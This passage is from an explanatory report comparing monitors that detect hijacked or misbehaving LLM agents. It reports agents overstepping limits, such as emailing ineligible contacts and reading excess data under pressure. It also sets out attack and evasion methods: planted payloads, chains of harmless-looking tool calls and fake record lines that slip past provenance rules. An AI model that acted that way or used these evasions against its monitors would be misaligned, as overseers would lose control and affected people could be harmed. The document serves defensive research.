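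TraceAegis checks a new run by splitting it into units in the same way and looking for each one among the units from past runs. This structural check flags a run that calls orthopaedics before the keyword tool. If every unit has appeared before, a language model compares each unit's conditions with the rule. This semantic check flags a run in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

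The semantic check is instructed to accept a set of conditions if at least one item has a similar meaning to one in the rule, even if the set includes extra items. This avoids alarms over wording, but an attacker might get an unwanted item through by adding it to an otherwise normal request. Checking units separately can also miss an unusual number of them. If the agent opened all 18 checklists for one patient, every unit would be familiar, and only the semantic check could detect that the symptoms didn't justify them.

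### How well TraceAegis performed

Liu and colleagues tested the program on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. For each agent they produced 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an order that was new to the program, for example because a user told the clinic agent to search the disk for sensitive files. The other half were meant to have a familiar order but wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

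They ran TraceAegis with five language models. F1, the last figure for each agent, is the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision:

| Model | Clinic: detection | Clinic: precision | Clinic: F1 | Purchasing: detection | Purchasing: precision | Purchasing: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 0.965 | 93.3% | 93.0% | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 92.7% | 0.948 | 93.3% | 94.0% | 0.936 |
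| Qwen3-235B | 96.7% | 91.8% | 0.942 | 93.0% | 88.3% | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 85.7% | 0.897 | 86.3% | 98.9% | 0.922 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | 72.2% | 0.814 | 71.3% | 76.7% | 0.739 |

The published figures are consistent with a test on about 300 of each agent's 1,300 harmless traces, so the other 1,000 probably served as the past runs. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 harmless traces in the clinic (3%) and 21 in purchasing (7%). With Gemma it wrongly flagged about 108 in the clinic (36%), so the false-alarm rate depends heavily on the model.

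Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3 detected 77.7% of the anomalies in the clinic and 75.7% in purchasing. Its precision was already 94.0% and 95.0%, so the main benefit of TraceAegis was finding more anomalies.

In purchasing, TraceAegis found all 150 anomalies in the order of tool calls with every model. Wrong content was harder to detect. DeepSeek-V3 missed 20 of 150 cases and Gemma missed 86. One of these errors was a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, sent to the equipment division.

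Liu and colleagues removed parts of the program one at a time to see which mattered. Without the levels, F1 with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 0.965 to 0.756. The language model then had to write rules for whole runs, and in one case it mixed visits to three departments into a single rule and left out part of the oncology visit. Removing the conditions lowered F1 only to 0.908.

Without the conditions, the program still found 91.7% of the 300 anomalies, which must include at least 125 of the 150 with a supposedly familiar order. This is odd, because a check of order alone shouldn't find those. Perhaps the language model still judged some of the content, or many of these traces had an unusual order after all. They averaged 6.63 calls, compared with 4.67 for harmless traces.

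Such differences in length can make a test easier than real use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that trace length alone separates hijacked runs from harmless ones on AgentDojo with an AUROC of 0.675. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

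Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company. The company's red team, a group that attacks its own employer's systems, targeted an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in code. This agent normally gathers context, prepares it, analyses the code, verifies its findings in a running program and writes a report. In one attack, a configuration file in a public repository contained a hidden payload that made the agent write the report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 sequence anomalies, a detection rate of 94.3%, which Liu and colleagues call accuracy. They don't report how many harmless runs TraceAegis flagged, so its precision in this exercise can't be calculated.

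The evidence therefore comes from two scripted workflows with anomalies the researchers created, and one exercise on an agent that also follows a fixed pattern. None of the tests involved stolen credentials, and a thief who sent requests directly to the payment system would bypass the gateway.

### Harmless calls that combine into an attack

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last looks harmless by itself. In one, the attacker asks an agent to compress an important patent document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy contains everything. When the attacker then asks it to clear out all compressed files, the agent destroys the only remaining copy.

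In these cases the attacker writes to the agent directly, like the false shift manager in the shop's chat, rather than planting text. One language model plans a chain of tool calls, and another runs each call in a simulated workplace and repairs those that fail. A third writes innocent-sounding requests that lead to the early calls. The agent under test receives the requests and early calls as its history, as if it had already made those calls. The attacker then has up to three turns to get it to make the last call.

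On average, 91.2% of the attacks succeeded across eight models from 2024 and 2025. In a comparison on 390 cases, 95.1% succeeded with the invented history and 72.8% without it. The attacker knew what tools and data the agent had. When Li and colleagues moved to real MCP tools and required the attacker to find the data, the success rate was 35.5% on 32 tasks.

Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to summarise what the user had been trying to achieve over all the turns, but this lowered the attack success rate only from 93.4% to 87.0%. They didn't test a separate monitor that checks sequences of tool calls. Such a monitor might struggle with the patent document too, because compressing a file, deleting the original and clearing out old archives is normal housekeeping. The chain is harmful because all three calls affect the same document, which the names and order of the tools don't show.

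### Rules written in advance

A security team can also specify suspicious sequences without learning them from past runs. ChainWatch, the design by Narayan and colleagues, assumes that an attack moves through six stages: exploring the tools, building trust, injecting instructions, gaining more access, moving to other servers or agents, and sending data out.

Nobody can observe these stages directly, so the design uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that estimates the most likely series of stages from what the calls look like at each stage and how often one stage follows another. The design then checks the last ten calls against five rules. One rule blocks a call that sends data out if the data came from a suspicious read up to five calls earlier, and another warns when the session jumps ahead by two or more stages.

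Narayan and colleagues traced five known or illustrative attacks through the design on paper, choosing the values themselves. In one, an attacker uses a banking agent to check the balance, list the payees, add a new payee and transfer money. ChainWatch would warn at the third call and block the fourth. But a customer paying a new plumber could cause the same four calls. Since nobody has built the system, it has no measured detection rate or precision. Narayan and colleagues expect that the rule about sensitive data moving between servers could cause false alarms in companies whose work spans several services.

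A window of ten calls can also be too short. The thief who used Drift's credential at Cloudflare went through similar stages, from listing the types of data to exporting the support cases, but took five days.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, did measure their rules. They wrote them in a logic that can refer to earlier events and ran them on recorded traces with an existing checking program called MonPoly. The rule for destructive actions is:

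`□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))`

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier point", so every destructive action needs an earlier approval. Four similar rules cover switching off protections, spending money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices.

The five rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In just over half of the successful attacks, the first alarm came before the last harmful call, usually one call earlier. The rules also flagged the last call in 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). STAC contains no harmless runs, so that result has no false alarm rate or precision.

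These detection rates are weak evidence of how well checking the order of calls works. AgentDojo gives the agent one request and lets it work alone, so the user can't approve anything along the way. The rules therefore flag every call of a risky type, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same results. In the simulated bank, where the agent's job is to move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs.

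Approvals do occur in other settings. Kekatos and colleagues found an explicit approval before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 traces from τ-bench, a test in which agents must ask simulated customers before changing anything. The original rules might work better there, but τ-bench has no attacks to test them on.

### Checking where a value came from

A rule can use the history of a run without depending on a fixed order. In an example from Kekatos and colleagues, a banking agent makes the same three calls in two runs. It reads the inbox, fetches past transactions, and sends money. The recipient's account number appears among the past transactions in the harmless run, but only in the text of an email in the attack. Their rule therefore flags a transfer only if the recipient has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data.

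Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced false alarms in the bank from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for email recipients in the simulated office flagged 10.9% of harmless runs but only 39.2% of successful attacks.

An attacker could easily fool the first version of these rules. The program recognised known recipients by the format of the text, so it accepted a planted line that looked like an account record. Adding one such line let 94% of the flagged bank attacks and 99% of the flagged office attacks pass. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rules to trust a value only if it came from a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still get through.

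The equivalent rule for the shop would let the agent email only addresses it had retrieved from the customer database. An attacker couldn't get around the rule by making an outside address in a planted ticket look like a customer record.

Precision depends on the ratio of attacks to harmless runs. The comparison below assumes equal numbers of each, as the TraceAegis test appears to have had. Precision would be lower at a real company, where attacks are much rarer.

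| Method | Tested on | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Clinic agent | 96.3% | about 3% | 96.7% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Purchasing agent | 93.3% | about 7% | 93.0% |
| Five approval rules | AgentDojo | 70.1% | 29.3% | about 71% |
| Five approval rules | STAC | 71.8% | no harmless runs | unknown |
| Known-payee rule | AgentDojo bank | 70.0% | 24.0% | about 74% |
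| Known-recipient rule | AgentDojo office | 39.2% | 10.9% | about 78% |
| ChainWatch | Not built | unknown | unknown | unknown |

TraceAegis has the best figures, but it also had the easiest conditions, since it had learned the workflow of the agent it was checking.

### How much the order contributes

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared detectors that had different information about the same runs. The attacks mostly changed the inputs and outputs of tools rather than which tools the agent called. A detector that used the tool names, their order, the length of responses and a coarse fingerprint of the inputs reached an AUROC of 0.640. The same kind of detector reached 0.917 when it used the text of inputs and outputs instead. The best detector, at 0.975, combined the text of all calls and ignored their order.

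This result probably overstates the value of content. All the attacks targeted one model, while the harmless runs came from eight, so the detectors may have partly recognised that model's writing style. The detectors also learned from labelled attacks, which a company may not have. But the comparison shows that order is a weak signal when an attacker only replaces one file name or customer number with another.

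Zavrak also found that the detector without text scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new. It had mostly learned which tools belong to which task. That could help a company whose agent repeats the same few tasks, and it may help explain why TraceAegis did so well on its two workflows. The detector wouldn't score as high on an agent that gets new kinds of tasks every week.

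### Which agents have an order to learn

Sequence baselines suit agents whose tasks require calls in a particular order. The clinic agent needs the symptom keywords before it can get a recommendation, and the purchasing agent needs an item's category before it can submit a request. The shop's support agent fits only partly. It always starts with a ticket and usually ends with a reply, but the lookups in between vary.

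A coding or research assistant calls its tools in a much less predictable order. Twelve tools allow 248,832 sequences of five calls, so even 1,800 past runs would cover less than 1% of them. A baseline that compared whole sequences would flag a lot of harmless work.

TraceAegis would tend to fail in the opposite direction. If every tool has come first in some past run, they all get the top level and each unit shrinks to a single call. The structural check then accepts tools the agent has used before in any order, and the security team gets no warning that the check has stopped working.

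A single odd run can start this process, because the published algorithm only moves tools towards the top. Suppose that in one of the clinic's past runs, the agent opened the orthopaedics checklist first. That tool moves to the top level, and the keyword and recommendation tools move up with it because they come before it in other runs. The program would then accept those three tools in any order. Someone who knows the workflow should therefore check the levels before they are used. If tools that depend on each other share a level, that person should look for the run that caused it.

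For open-ended assistants, the known-payee rule is a better template than a learned sequence because it works regardless of the order in which the agent looks things up. However, someone has to decide which sources to trust for each risky tool.

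## Checking access against the agent's stated purpose

A security team can write a baseline before an agent makes its first call by describing what the agent is for, and then compare each run with that description. *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* (Sekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2002) compares written specifications with learned baselines, using network traffic as the example. A learned baseline raises false alarms when a system does something legitimate for the first time. A written specification avoids these because it covers legitimate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, but it takes time to write, and a loose one can let attacks through.

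Sekar and colleagues could work from published network protocol standards, but the online shop has no equivalent document for its support agent. Somebody has to assemble one from the shop's data policy, the support team's job description and the agent's instructions, each of which contains part of the necessary information.

### Permissions, the request and the role

A permission check establishes only that the agent's token allows a call. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to read and export records because its organisation needs each action for some tasks. If a user asks for a summary of recent records, an export passes the permission check even though the request doesn't call for one.

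Zhu and Wang's design also compares each call with the user's current request. It turns the request into a short-lived certificate that lists the permitted actions and records, hides the export tool from the model, and blocks any call the model still makes to it. The certificate can only narrow the agent's permissions. It comes from the user's own message, so an instruction in an attachment can't widen it. In 306 trials with real models, no unsafe action went through, but the design still accepted unsafe actions as drafts at rates between 9% and 27%, which Zhu and Wang attribute to imprecise certificates.

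*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) also proposes creating a new policy for each request and having a fixed program enforce it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) adds that a run as a whole can serve the request even if one action in it doesn't. For example, a cooking assistant asked for recipes should search for them but has no reason to query the user's medical records.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor from Meta that compares an agent's actions with the user's request while the agent is running. After each action, a second language model receives the request, the agent's earlier reasoning and calls, and the new action, and checks whether the action pursues a different goal. Its instructions are to flag only actions clearly unrelated to the request and to let doubtful ones pass. In one example,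 a user asks for feedback on two named websites, the agent opens a third, and AlignmentCheck flags it.

Meta leaves tool results out of the monitor's input because planted text in them could manipulate the monitor too. On recorded AgentDojo runs, AlignmentCheck would have reduced attack success from 17.6% to 2.9%. It would also have reduced the share of tasks completed from 47.7% to 43.1%, because it stopped some harmless runs. These results used Llama 4 Maverick, a large model. Some smaller models stopped far more harmless work.

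Comparing an agent's access with the user's request works poorly if the user shouldn't have made that request. Suppose a warehouse worker at the shop asks the support agent what his neighbour has ordered this year. Reading the neighbour's orders is what he requested, so AlignmentCheck would have no basis for flagging it. Treating a customer's ticket as the request has the same weakness as deriving permissions from the ticket, because an attacker can write it.

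### Microsoft's Intent Profile

The Intent Profile, which Copty and colleagues at Microsoft published in November 2026, uses the agent's lasting role as the reference and treats the user's request as something to check against it. A language model writes the profile from three sources:

- **Organisational intent** is the company's policies, legal duties and security rules.
- **Role intent** is the responsibilities and limits of the job the agent does.
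- **Developer intent** is the agent's instructions, tools, data sources and expected workflows.

When the sources conflict, organisational intent overrides role intent, which overrides developer intent. A lower source can fill a gap but can't permit what a higher one prohibits. If the shop's data policy bans using support records for marketing, a developer can't make that use legitimate by adding "help the marketing team" to the agent's instructions.

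The profile has five parts. For the support agent, they might contain the following:

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent's mission and what counts as success | Resolve customers' problems with their own orders |
| Function | Tasks and workflows | Answer tickets and pass refunds to the refunds desk |
| Tools | Permitted tools and the conditions for using them | Email only the customer who opened the ticket, or a colleague |
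| Data | Permitted data and the purposes it may serve | Read payments only for the customer with the ticket |
| Boundaries | What the agent must refuse or pass on | Refuse staff requests for a customer's details without a ticket |

Copty and colleagues call a departure from the profile intent drift and define it as:

`Drift(τ, P) ⇔ there is a step t with C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0`

Here τ is the run, P is the profile, aₜ is the agent's action at step t, and hₜ is the context at that step. C is 1 if the action is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't, so a single inconsistent action makes the whole run a case of drift. No program can compute C exactly, and the detectors use a language model to estimate it.

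A request or planted text causes drift only if the agent acts on it. If the warehouse worker asks about his neighbour and the agent refuses, the run has preserved its intent. Reading the neighbour's orders would be a violation even if the agent never sent him the answer, because tool calls count as actions.

Writing the profile takes the most work, but a company has to repeat it only when the agent's configuration or the policies change, while it has to check every interaction against the profile. Copty and colleagues suggest that a small, fast model could do the checking once the profile is written, but they haven't tested this.

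### Sorting requests for 35 agents

In their first detection experiment, Copty and colleagues tested whether a profile helps a language model judge a request before the agent acts on it. They defined four classes of request. A benign request fits the agent's role. An out-of-scope request doesn't fit, but the user means no harm, as when an employee asks the support agent to check a supplier's contract. An abusive request is a deliberate attempt to use the agent for something outside its role, and a malicious request has an explicit attack goal, such as bypassing a security control.

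A program first assigned each sample a class, and GPT-5.4 then wrote policies, agent configurations and conversations to match. Of the 1,000 samples, 887 passed automatic checks, and these covered 35 invented agents. The researchers reviewed 100 of the 887 by hand and agreed with 98 of the labels.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro then classified the samples with different amounts of information. The main measure was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the four classes:

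| Information about the agent | Macro-F1 | Benign | Out-of-scope | Abusive | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 60% | 2% | 70% | 41% |
| Policies and configuration in full | 45% | 64% | 8% | 57% | 50% |
| Intent Profile | 79% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 72% |

Without a profile, the model labelled most out-of-scope requests as something else, usually benign. Adding the profile raised the share it labelled correctly by 74 percentage points. But the share of abusive requests it labelled correctly fell by 15.9 percentage points, although its "abusive" labels were right more often. The F1 scores don't show this drop.

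The gain is surprisingly large, given that the model in the second row had the same policies and configuration that went into the profile. A profile lists permitted tasks and prohibited behaviour explicitly, which probably makes the comparison easier. But the benchmark suits profiles unusually well, since its labels depend on whether an action falls within an agent's defined role. The Microsoft model that rejected unclear samples also appears to have written the profiles, so the remaining samples may be ones that its profiles explain well. I expect a smaller gain on a real company's policies, which are longer and less consistent than the short summaries in the test.

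### Detecting successful attacks on AgentDojo

The second experiment is closer to access monitoring because the detectors judged what agents had done. Copty and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo and obtained 10,536 usable runs. Attacks succeeded in 2,480 and failed in 7,959; the other 97 contained no attack. The labels came from AgentDojo's own check, not a language model.

Four monitors, also using GPT-4o, scored each run from 0 to 1. The main measure was AUROC, here the chance that a successful attack outscores another run. It doesn't depend on where a company sets the alarm threshold. Detection rate and precision do, and Copty and colleagues report them for a threshold of 0.5. The false alarm rates below follow from those figures:

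| Monitor | AUROC | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The run without information about the agent | 0.843 | 70.1% | 65.3% | about 11% |
| The run and the agent's configuration | 0.897 | 91.4% | 68.4% | about 13% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.909 | 91.2% | 95.9% | about 1% |
| The run and the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 93.3% | 75.9% | about 9% |

The profile monitor has the best AUROC, but AlignmentCheck looks more useful at this threshold, because the profile monitor found only about 50 more attacks while raising about 640 more false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the profile monitor's false alarms. Copty and colleagues say it does particularly well when the false alarm rate is low, but they state its detection rate only at a 9% false alarm rate.

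AlignmentCheck's AUROC of 0.909 is also oddly low for a monitor that finds 91.2% of attacks with about 1% false alarms. Ranking the runs at random on each side of the threshold would have given an AUROC of about 0.95, the same as the profile monitor's. The lower value means that the attacks AlignmentCheck missed scored below nearly all the runs without a successful attack. AlignmentCheck normally outputs only yes or no, and Copty and colleagues changed it to give a score, which may explain the odd ranking. The profile's lead therefore depends mostly on how AlignmentCheck ranks runs that it wouldn't flag anyway.

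Some of the profile monitor's false alarms may have been correct under the definition of drift. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal. If planted text told an agent to read a private file and send it, but the agent only read it, AgentDojo would record a failed attack even though the read could violate the profile.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing the agent's purpose. The profiles in this test included rules about how far to trust tool results and where the values in a call may come from, and Copty and colleagues don't report a test without these rules. The known-payee rule works on the same principle and needs no description of the agent's job.

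The experiment covers only four agents and one model from 2024. Only 97 runs were free of attacks, too few to estimate reliably how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work. User requests in AgentDojo are always treated as legitimate, so the experiment can't test the main reason for using a role as the reference. All the evidence on out-of-scope requests comes from synthetic samples from Microsoft, which sells tools for controlling agents.

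### When nobody has written the purpose down

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's instructions leave out its limits. Voroshilov simulated a small Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 contacts and told an agent to email quarterly updates. Only 14 contacts were eligible because they were existing clients, were classed as professional investors, and had agreed to marketing. A simulated manager then complained six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to ignore a rule.

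When the instructions included the three conditions, the agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When they described its role only as helping with client communications and reporting, it emailed ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and reached up to 220 people.

In each of these 30 runs, the agent ran at least one search that was too wide. A monitor that checked only outgoing email would have missed the excess reads in the 11 runs where the agent knew the conditions and emailed no one ineligible. Each email looked correct by itself, so a person reviewing the messages wouldn't have noticed the problem either.

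A profile based only on the vague instructions wouldn't have classed the wide searches as violations. The missing conditions would have had to come from the company's policies, and Voroshilov points out that in small firms these may be unwritten and known only to a compliance officer. His test covers one invented firm and mainly one model. He scored the runs himself and has a commercial interest in advising companies on AI governance, so the large difference is more informative than the exact rates.

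Copty and colleagues also tried adding the profile to the agent's instructions. In simulated responses, refusals of out-of-scope requests rose from 49% to 77%, while full completion of benign requests fell from 97% to 94%. A company can therefore use the same profile for prevention as well as monitoring.

### Learned and declared baselines on the same cases

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of learning from a limited history. The system learned rules for the inputs, timing and order of tool calls in a research assistant and an IT support application, using 60 harmless runs of each. The rules caught 18 of 20 new runs with misleading inputs but also rejected 8 of 80 harmless ones. Half of those 8 had unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest departed from the workflows in the history.

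Learned rules can also allow more access than they appear to. One of the published rules is supposed to let the research assistant read text files in only two folders, but as printed, its pattern ends with an alternative that accepts any path that contains no spaces and ends in ".txt", including paths in a personnel folder.

When the agent answers the warehouse worker's question, it reads a few orders, as it does all day, so a baseline of past access counts doesn't flag the reads. The profile forbids them because no ticket from the neighbour justifies them.

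The shop's new warranties are the opposite case, because the baseline of counts flagged the agent's first legitimate read of the warranty table. The profile allows that read if the shop adds warranty claims to it before launching the warranties. Otherwise, the profile also raises false alarms until somebody updates it.

| Case | Permissions | Request | Role | Past access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker asks about his neighbour's orders | Allowed | Matches | Violates | Looks normal |
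| A customer makes the first warranty claim | Allowed | Matches | Matches, if the profile is up to date | New table |
| A planted ticket requests forty other customers' payments | Allowed | Matches, if the ticket counts as the request | Violates | Below the volume threshold |
| A thief uses the agent's token to read a few payments of customers with open tickets | Allowed | No request | Looks normal | Looks normal, except perhaps the source |

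The planted ticket adds 96 rows to a typical task's 60, which gives a volume score of about 4.3, below the shop's threshold of 5. The profile still catches the attack because it restricts whose payments the agent may read.

A profile might not limit how much data the agent reads, however. If the agent reads every payment a customer has made in ten years to answer a question about last week, the data belongs to the right customer, and only the number of records is unusual. Sekar and colleagues combined the two kinds of baseline for this reason. They specified how a network connection should proceed, then learned how often each step normally occurs. A single timeout is normal, but an attacker scanning for computers sends many messages to addresses that don't exist, which causes an unusual number of timeouts. On test data from 1999, the combination found all the attacks of the kinds it was meant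 to detect, with an average of 5.5 false alarms a day.

### Why a profile says little about a stolen token

The profile monitor examines an agent's run, which includes a user's request, tool calls, results and a final answer. A thief who uses the agent's credential to send requests straight to the payment system creates no such run, so the monitor has nothing to examine. Copty and colleagues designed it for attackers who write to the agent or plant text for it to read, and their list of attacker capabilities doesn't include stealing the agent's credential.

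The shop could instead apply the profile's data rules to the payment system's log, but a thief who reads a few payments of customers with open tickets would satisfy those rules. The profile describes which data the agent may use and for what purpose. The log records only which data was read, so the thief's reads would look the same as the agent's.

A profile can help when the thief's queries don't fit the agent's job. Suppose a profile had limited Cloudflare's Drift chatbot to passing on visitors' messages. The attacker counted users and checked API limits, and anyone who compared Salesforce's log with the profile could have seen that both actions violated it, even without a history of the chatbot's behavior. If the attacker had only looked up individual visitors, as the chatbot might do itself, the same check would have found nothing wrong.

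## False alarms and missed attacks

Researchers often test detectors on about equal numbers of attacks and harmless runs. At a company, nearly all runs are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

TraceAegis, the program that learns a workflow from past runs, did best on the clinic agent. It caught 289 of 300 abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 harmless ones. Liu and colleagues don't state the number of false alarms, but it can be calculated from their published precision and accuracy.

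Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day and attackers succeed in redirecting 10 of them. With the same error rates, TraceAegis would flag about 10 attacked runs and 333 harmless ones. Roughly 3% of its alarms would be real, compared with 97% in the test. The program would be working exactly as well as before, and only the mix of runs would have changed:

`precision = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))`

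Here d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate, and a is the share of runs that are attacks.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He concluded that what limits a detector is mainly its false alarm rate. In the example, raising the detection rate from 96.3% to 100% would catch one more attack about every three days and leave all 333 daily false alarms in place. Lowering the false alarm rate has a much larger effect on precision:

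| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 333 | about 10 | 3% |
| 1% | 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1 | about 10 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about 0.1%, or one harmless run in a thousand. This matches the share of attacks in the example because, when a detector catches nearly every attack, precision reaches one half only if the false alarm rate is as low as the attack rate.

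Nobody knows the attack rate at a typical company, so 10 in 10,000 is an assumption. The precision of TraceAegis would be about 23% with 100 attacks a day and 0.3% with one.

Whether a company can tolerate low precision depends on how many alarms it gets. If each takes ten minutes to check, 343 alarms a day would take 57 hours, which is full-time work for about seven people. The online shop handles sixty tickets a day and would get about two false alarms, which one person could check. But if one run in a thousand were an attack, a real alarm would come about every 17 days, after about 33 false ones, and by then that person may have stopped looking closely.

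False alarms also tend to come in groups, like those about the shop's new warranty table, and the agent's owner can clear a whole group with one decision. The owner therefore has fewer decisions to make than there are alarms, but the same decision would also clear any alarms caused by an attack on that table.

A small test can't show that a detector is good enough. If a detector raises ten false alarms in 300 harmless runs, its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. Even if it raises none in 300 runs, the rate could be 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. The company in the example makes that many runs in a morning, and the shop in fifty days. Running a detector on old logs and counting its alarms is therefore an easy test, and probably more useful than any published score.

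### Where the 29.3% figure comes from

A formal monitor is a program that checks runs against rules written in logic. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) states that these monitors catch most attacks but flag 29.3% of benign runs. The figure comes from Kekatos and colleagues, whose five approval rules flagged 36 of 123 benign runs in AgentDojo.

At 10,000 runs a day, 10 of them attacks, those rules would produce 7 real alarms and about 2,930 false ones, so only about one alarm in 420 would be real. The false-alarm rate is based on just 123 runs and could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%, but the rules would be unusable as an alarm even at the low end.

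Treating 29.3% as typical of formal monitors would be wrong, because these rules require approvals that nobody can give during an AgentDojo run. Kekatos and colleagues ask designers of future tests to make approvals possible, since otherwise even the most detailed log cannot contain them.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) reports a far lower rate on the same benchmark for another formal monitor, ContrAgent. Its rules, called contracts, cover both single calls and the history of calls. One contract forbids refunds before an approval and caps them at $42, so ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even after somebody has approved it.

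ContrAgent's contracts for AgentDojo check where a value came from. They treat a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool result and the user never mentioned it. They block a call that changes something, such as an email or a payment, if the target is untrusted and isn't among the task's legitimate targets. On recorded runs from 22 language models, the contracts would have reduced attack success from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false alarms on 0.8% of harmless tasks.

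The two monitors differ mainly in the task information they use. The approval rules are the same for every task, whereas ContrAgent's list of legitimate targets came partly from AgentDojo's reference solutions. A company has no reference solutions for future tickets, so its false alarm rate would probably be higher. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, which publishes the software ContrAgent was developed from.

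The same sum gives a low precision for every detector with published figures from which both error rates can be worked out:

| Detector | Tested on | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent | AgentDojo, 22 models | 71% | 0.8% | 7 | 80 | 8% |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 91.2% | 1.2% | 9 | 120 | 7% |
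| TraceAegis | Clinic agent | 96.3% | 3.3% | 10 | 333 | 3% |
| Intent Profile monitor | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 93.3% | 9.1% | 9 | 911 | 1% |
| Five approval rules | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 70.1% | 29.3% | 7 | 2,927 | 0.2% |

ContrAgent's detection rate is the share of otherwise successful attacks that it would have stopped. The false alarm rates of AlignmentCheck and the profile monitor come mostly from runs that contained a failed attack. Ordinary runs might trigger fewer alarms, since they contain no planted text.

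The false-alarm rate also varies with the agent's model. Xiao and colleagues applied one set of contracts to recorded customer-service runs from 23 models. They found false alarms on less than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the models, but on 4.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. A company that replaces its agent's model should therefore measure the rate again.

An alarm can also be useless even when it correctly reports a broken rule. The written policies for one set of simulated customer-service agents forbid messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. A monitor that enforced the whole policy would flag nearly every successful run, so whoever writes the monitor's rules has to leave out those unrelated to security.

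### Any change, or only a harmful one

Zheng and colleagues measured a trade-off that also applies to access baselines. They studied commit guards, which check when an agent writes to a database whether anything has changed since the agent last read it. For example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to publish it. Before the agent publishes it, someone may update an audit note on the snapshot, which is harmless, or mark the validation as failed.

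A guard that compares version numbers blocks publication in both cases because both changes raise the number, while a guard that checks the conditions for publishing blocks it only if the validation has failed. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, the version guard blocked 80% of the writes, a guard that reacted to any change anywhere in the test system blocked all of them, and the guard that checked conditions blocked none. All three stopped every unsafe write that the declared conditions covered.

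The researchers then added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The guard that checked conditions let all five through, while the version guard stopped three.

A baseline of past access is like the version guard because it reacts to anything new, while a written profile is like the guard that checks conditions. The percentages don't apply to access monitoring because the experiment tested database writes rather than reads, and the researchers chose the mix of changes.

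### Attacks that leave no deviation

A lower threshold catches more attacks only if those attacks change something the baseline measures. The planted ticket that made the shop's agent email a single customer's record did not change which tables the agent read or how many rows.

ContrAgent's misses roughly indicate how common such attacks are. About 29% of the otherwise successful attacks got past it. Of these, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others succeeded through the agent's written reply. The remaining 18% used tool calls whose values were all legitimate, so the monitor had no untrusted target to block. At the shop, such a call could send a real customer with an open ticket an email listing someone else's payments.

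That 18% amounts to only about 5% of all otherwise successful attacks. However, AgentDojo's attacker goals are fixed, and its attackers don't try to look normal. An attacker who knew about the monitor could choose legitimate values, so the share would probably be higher in practice.

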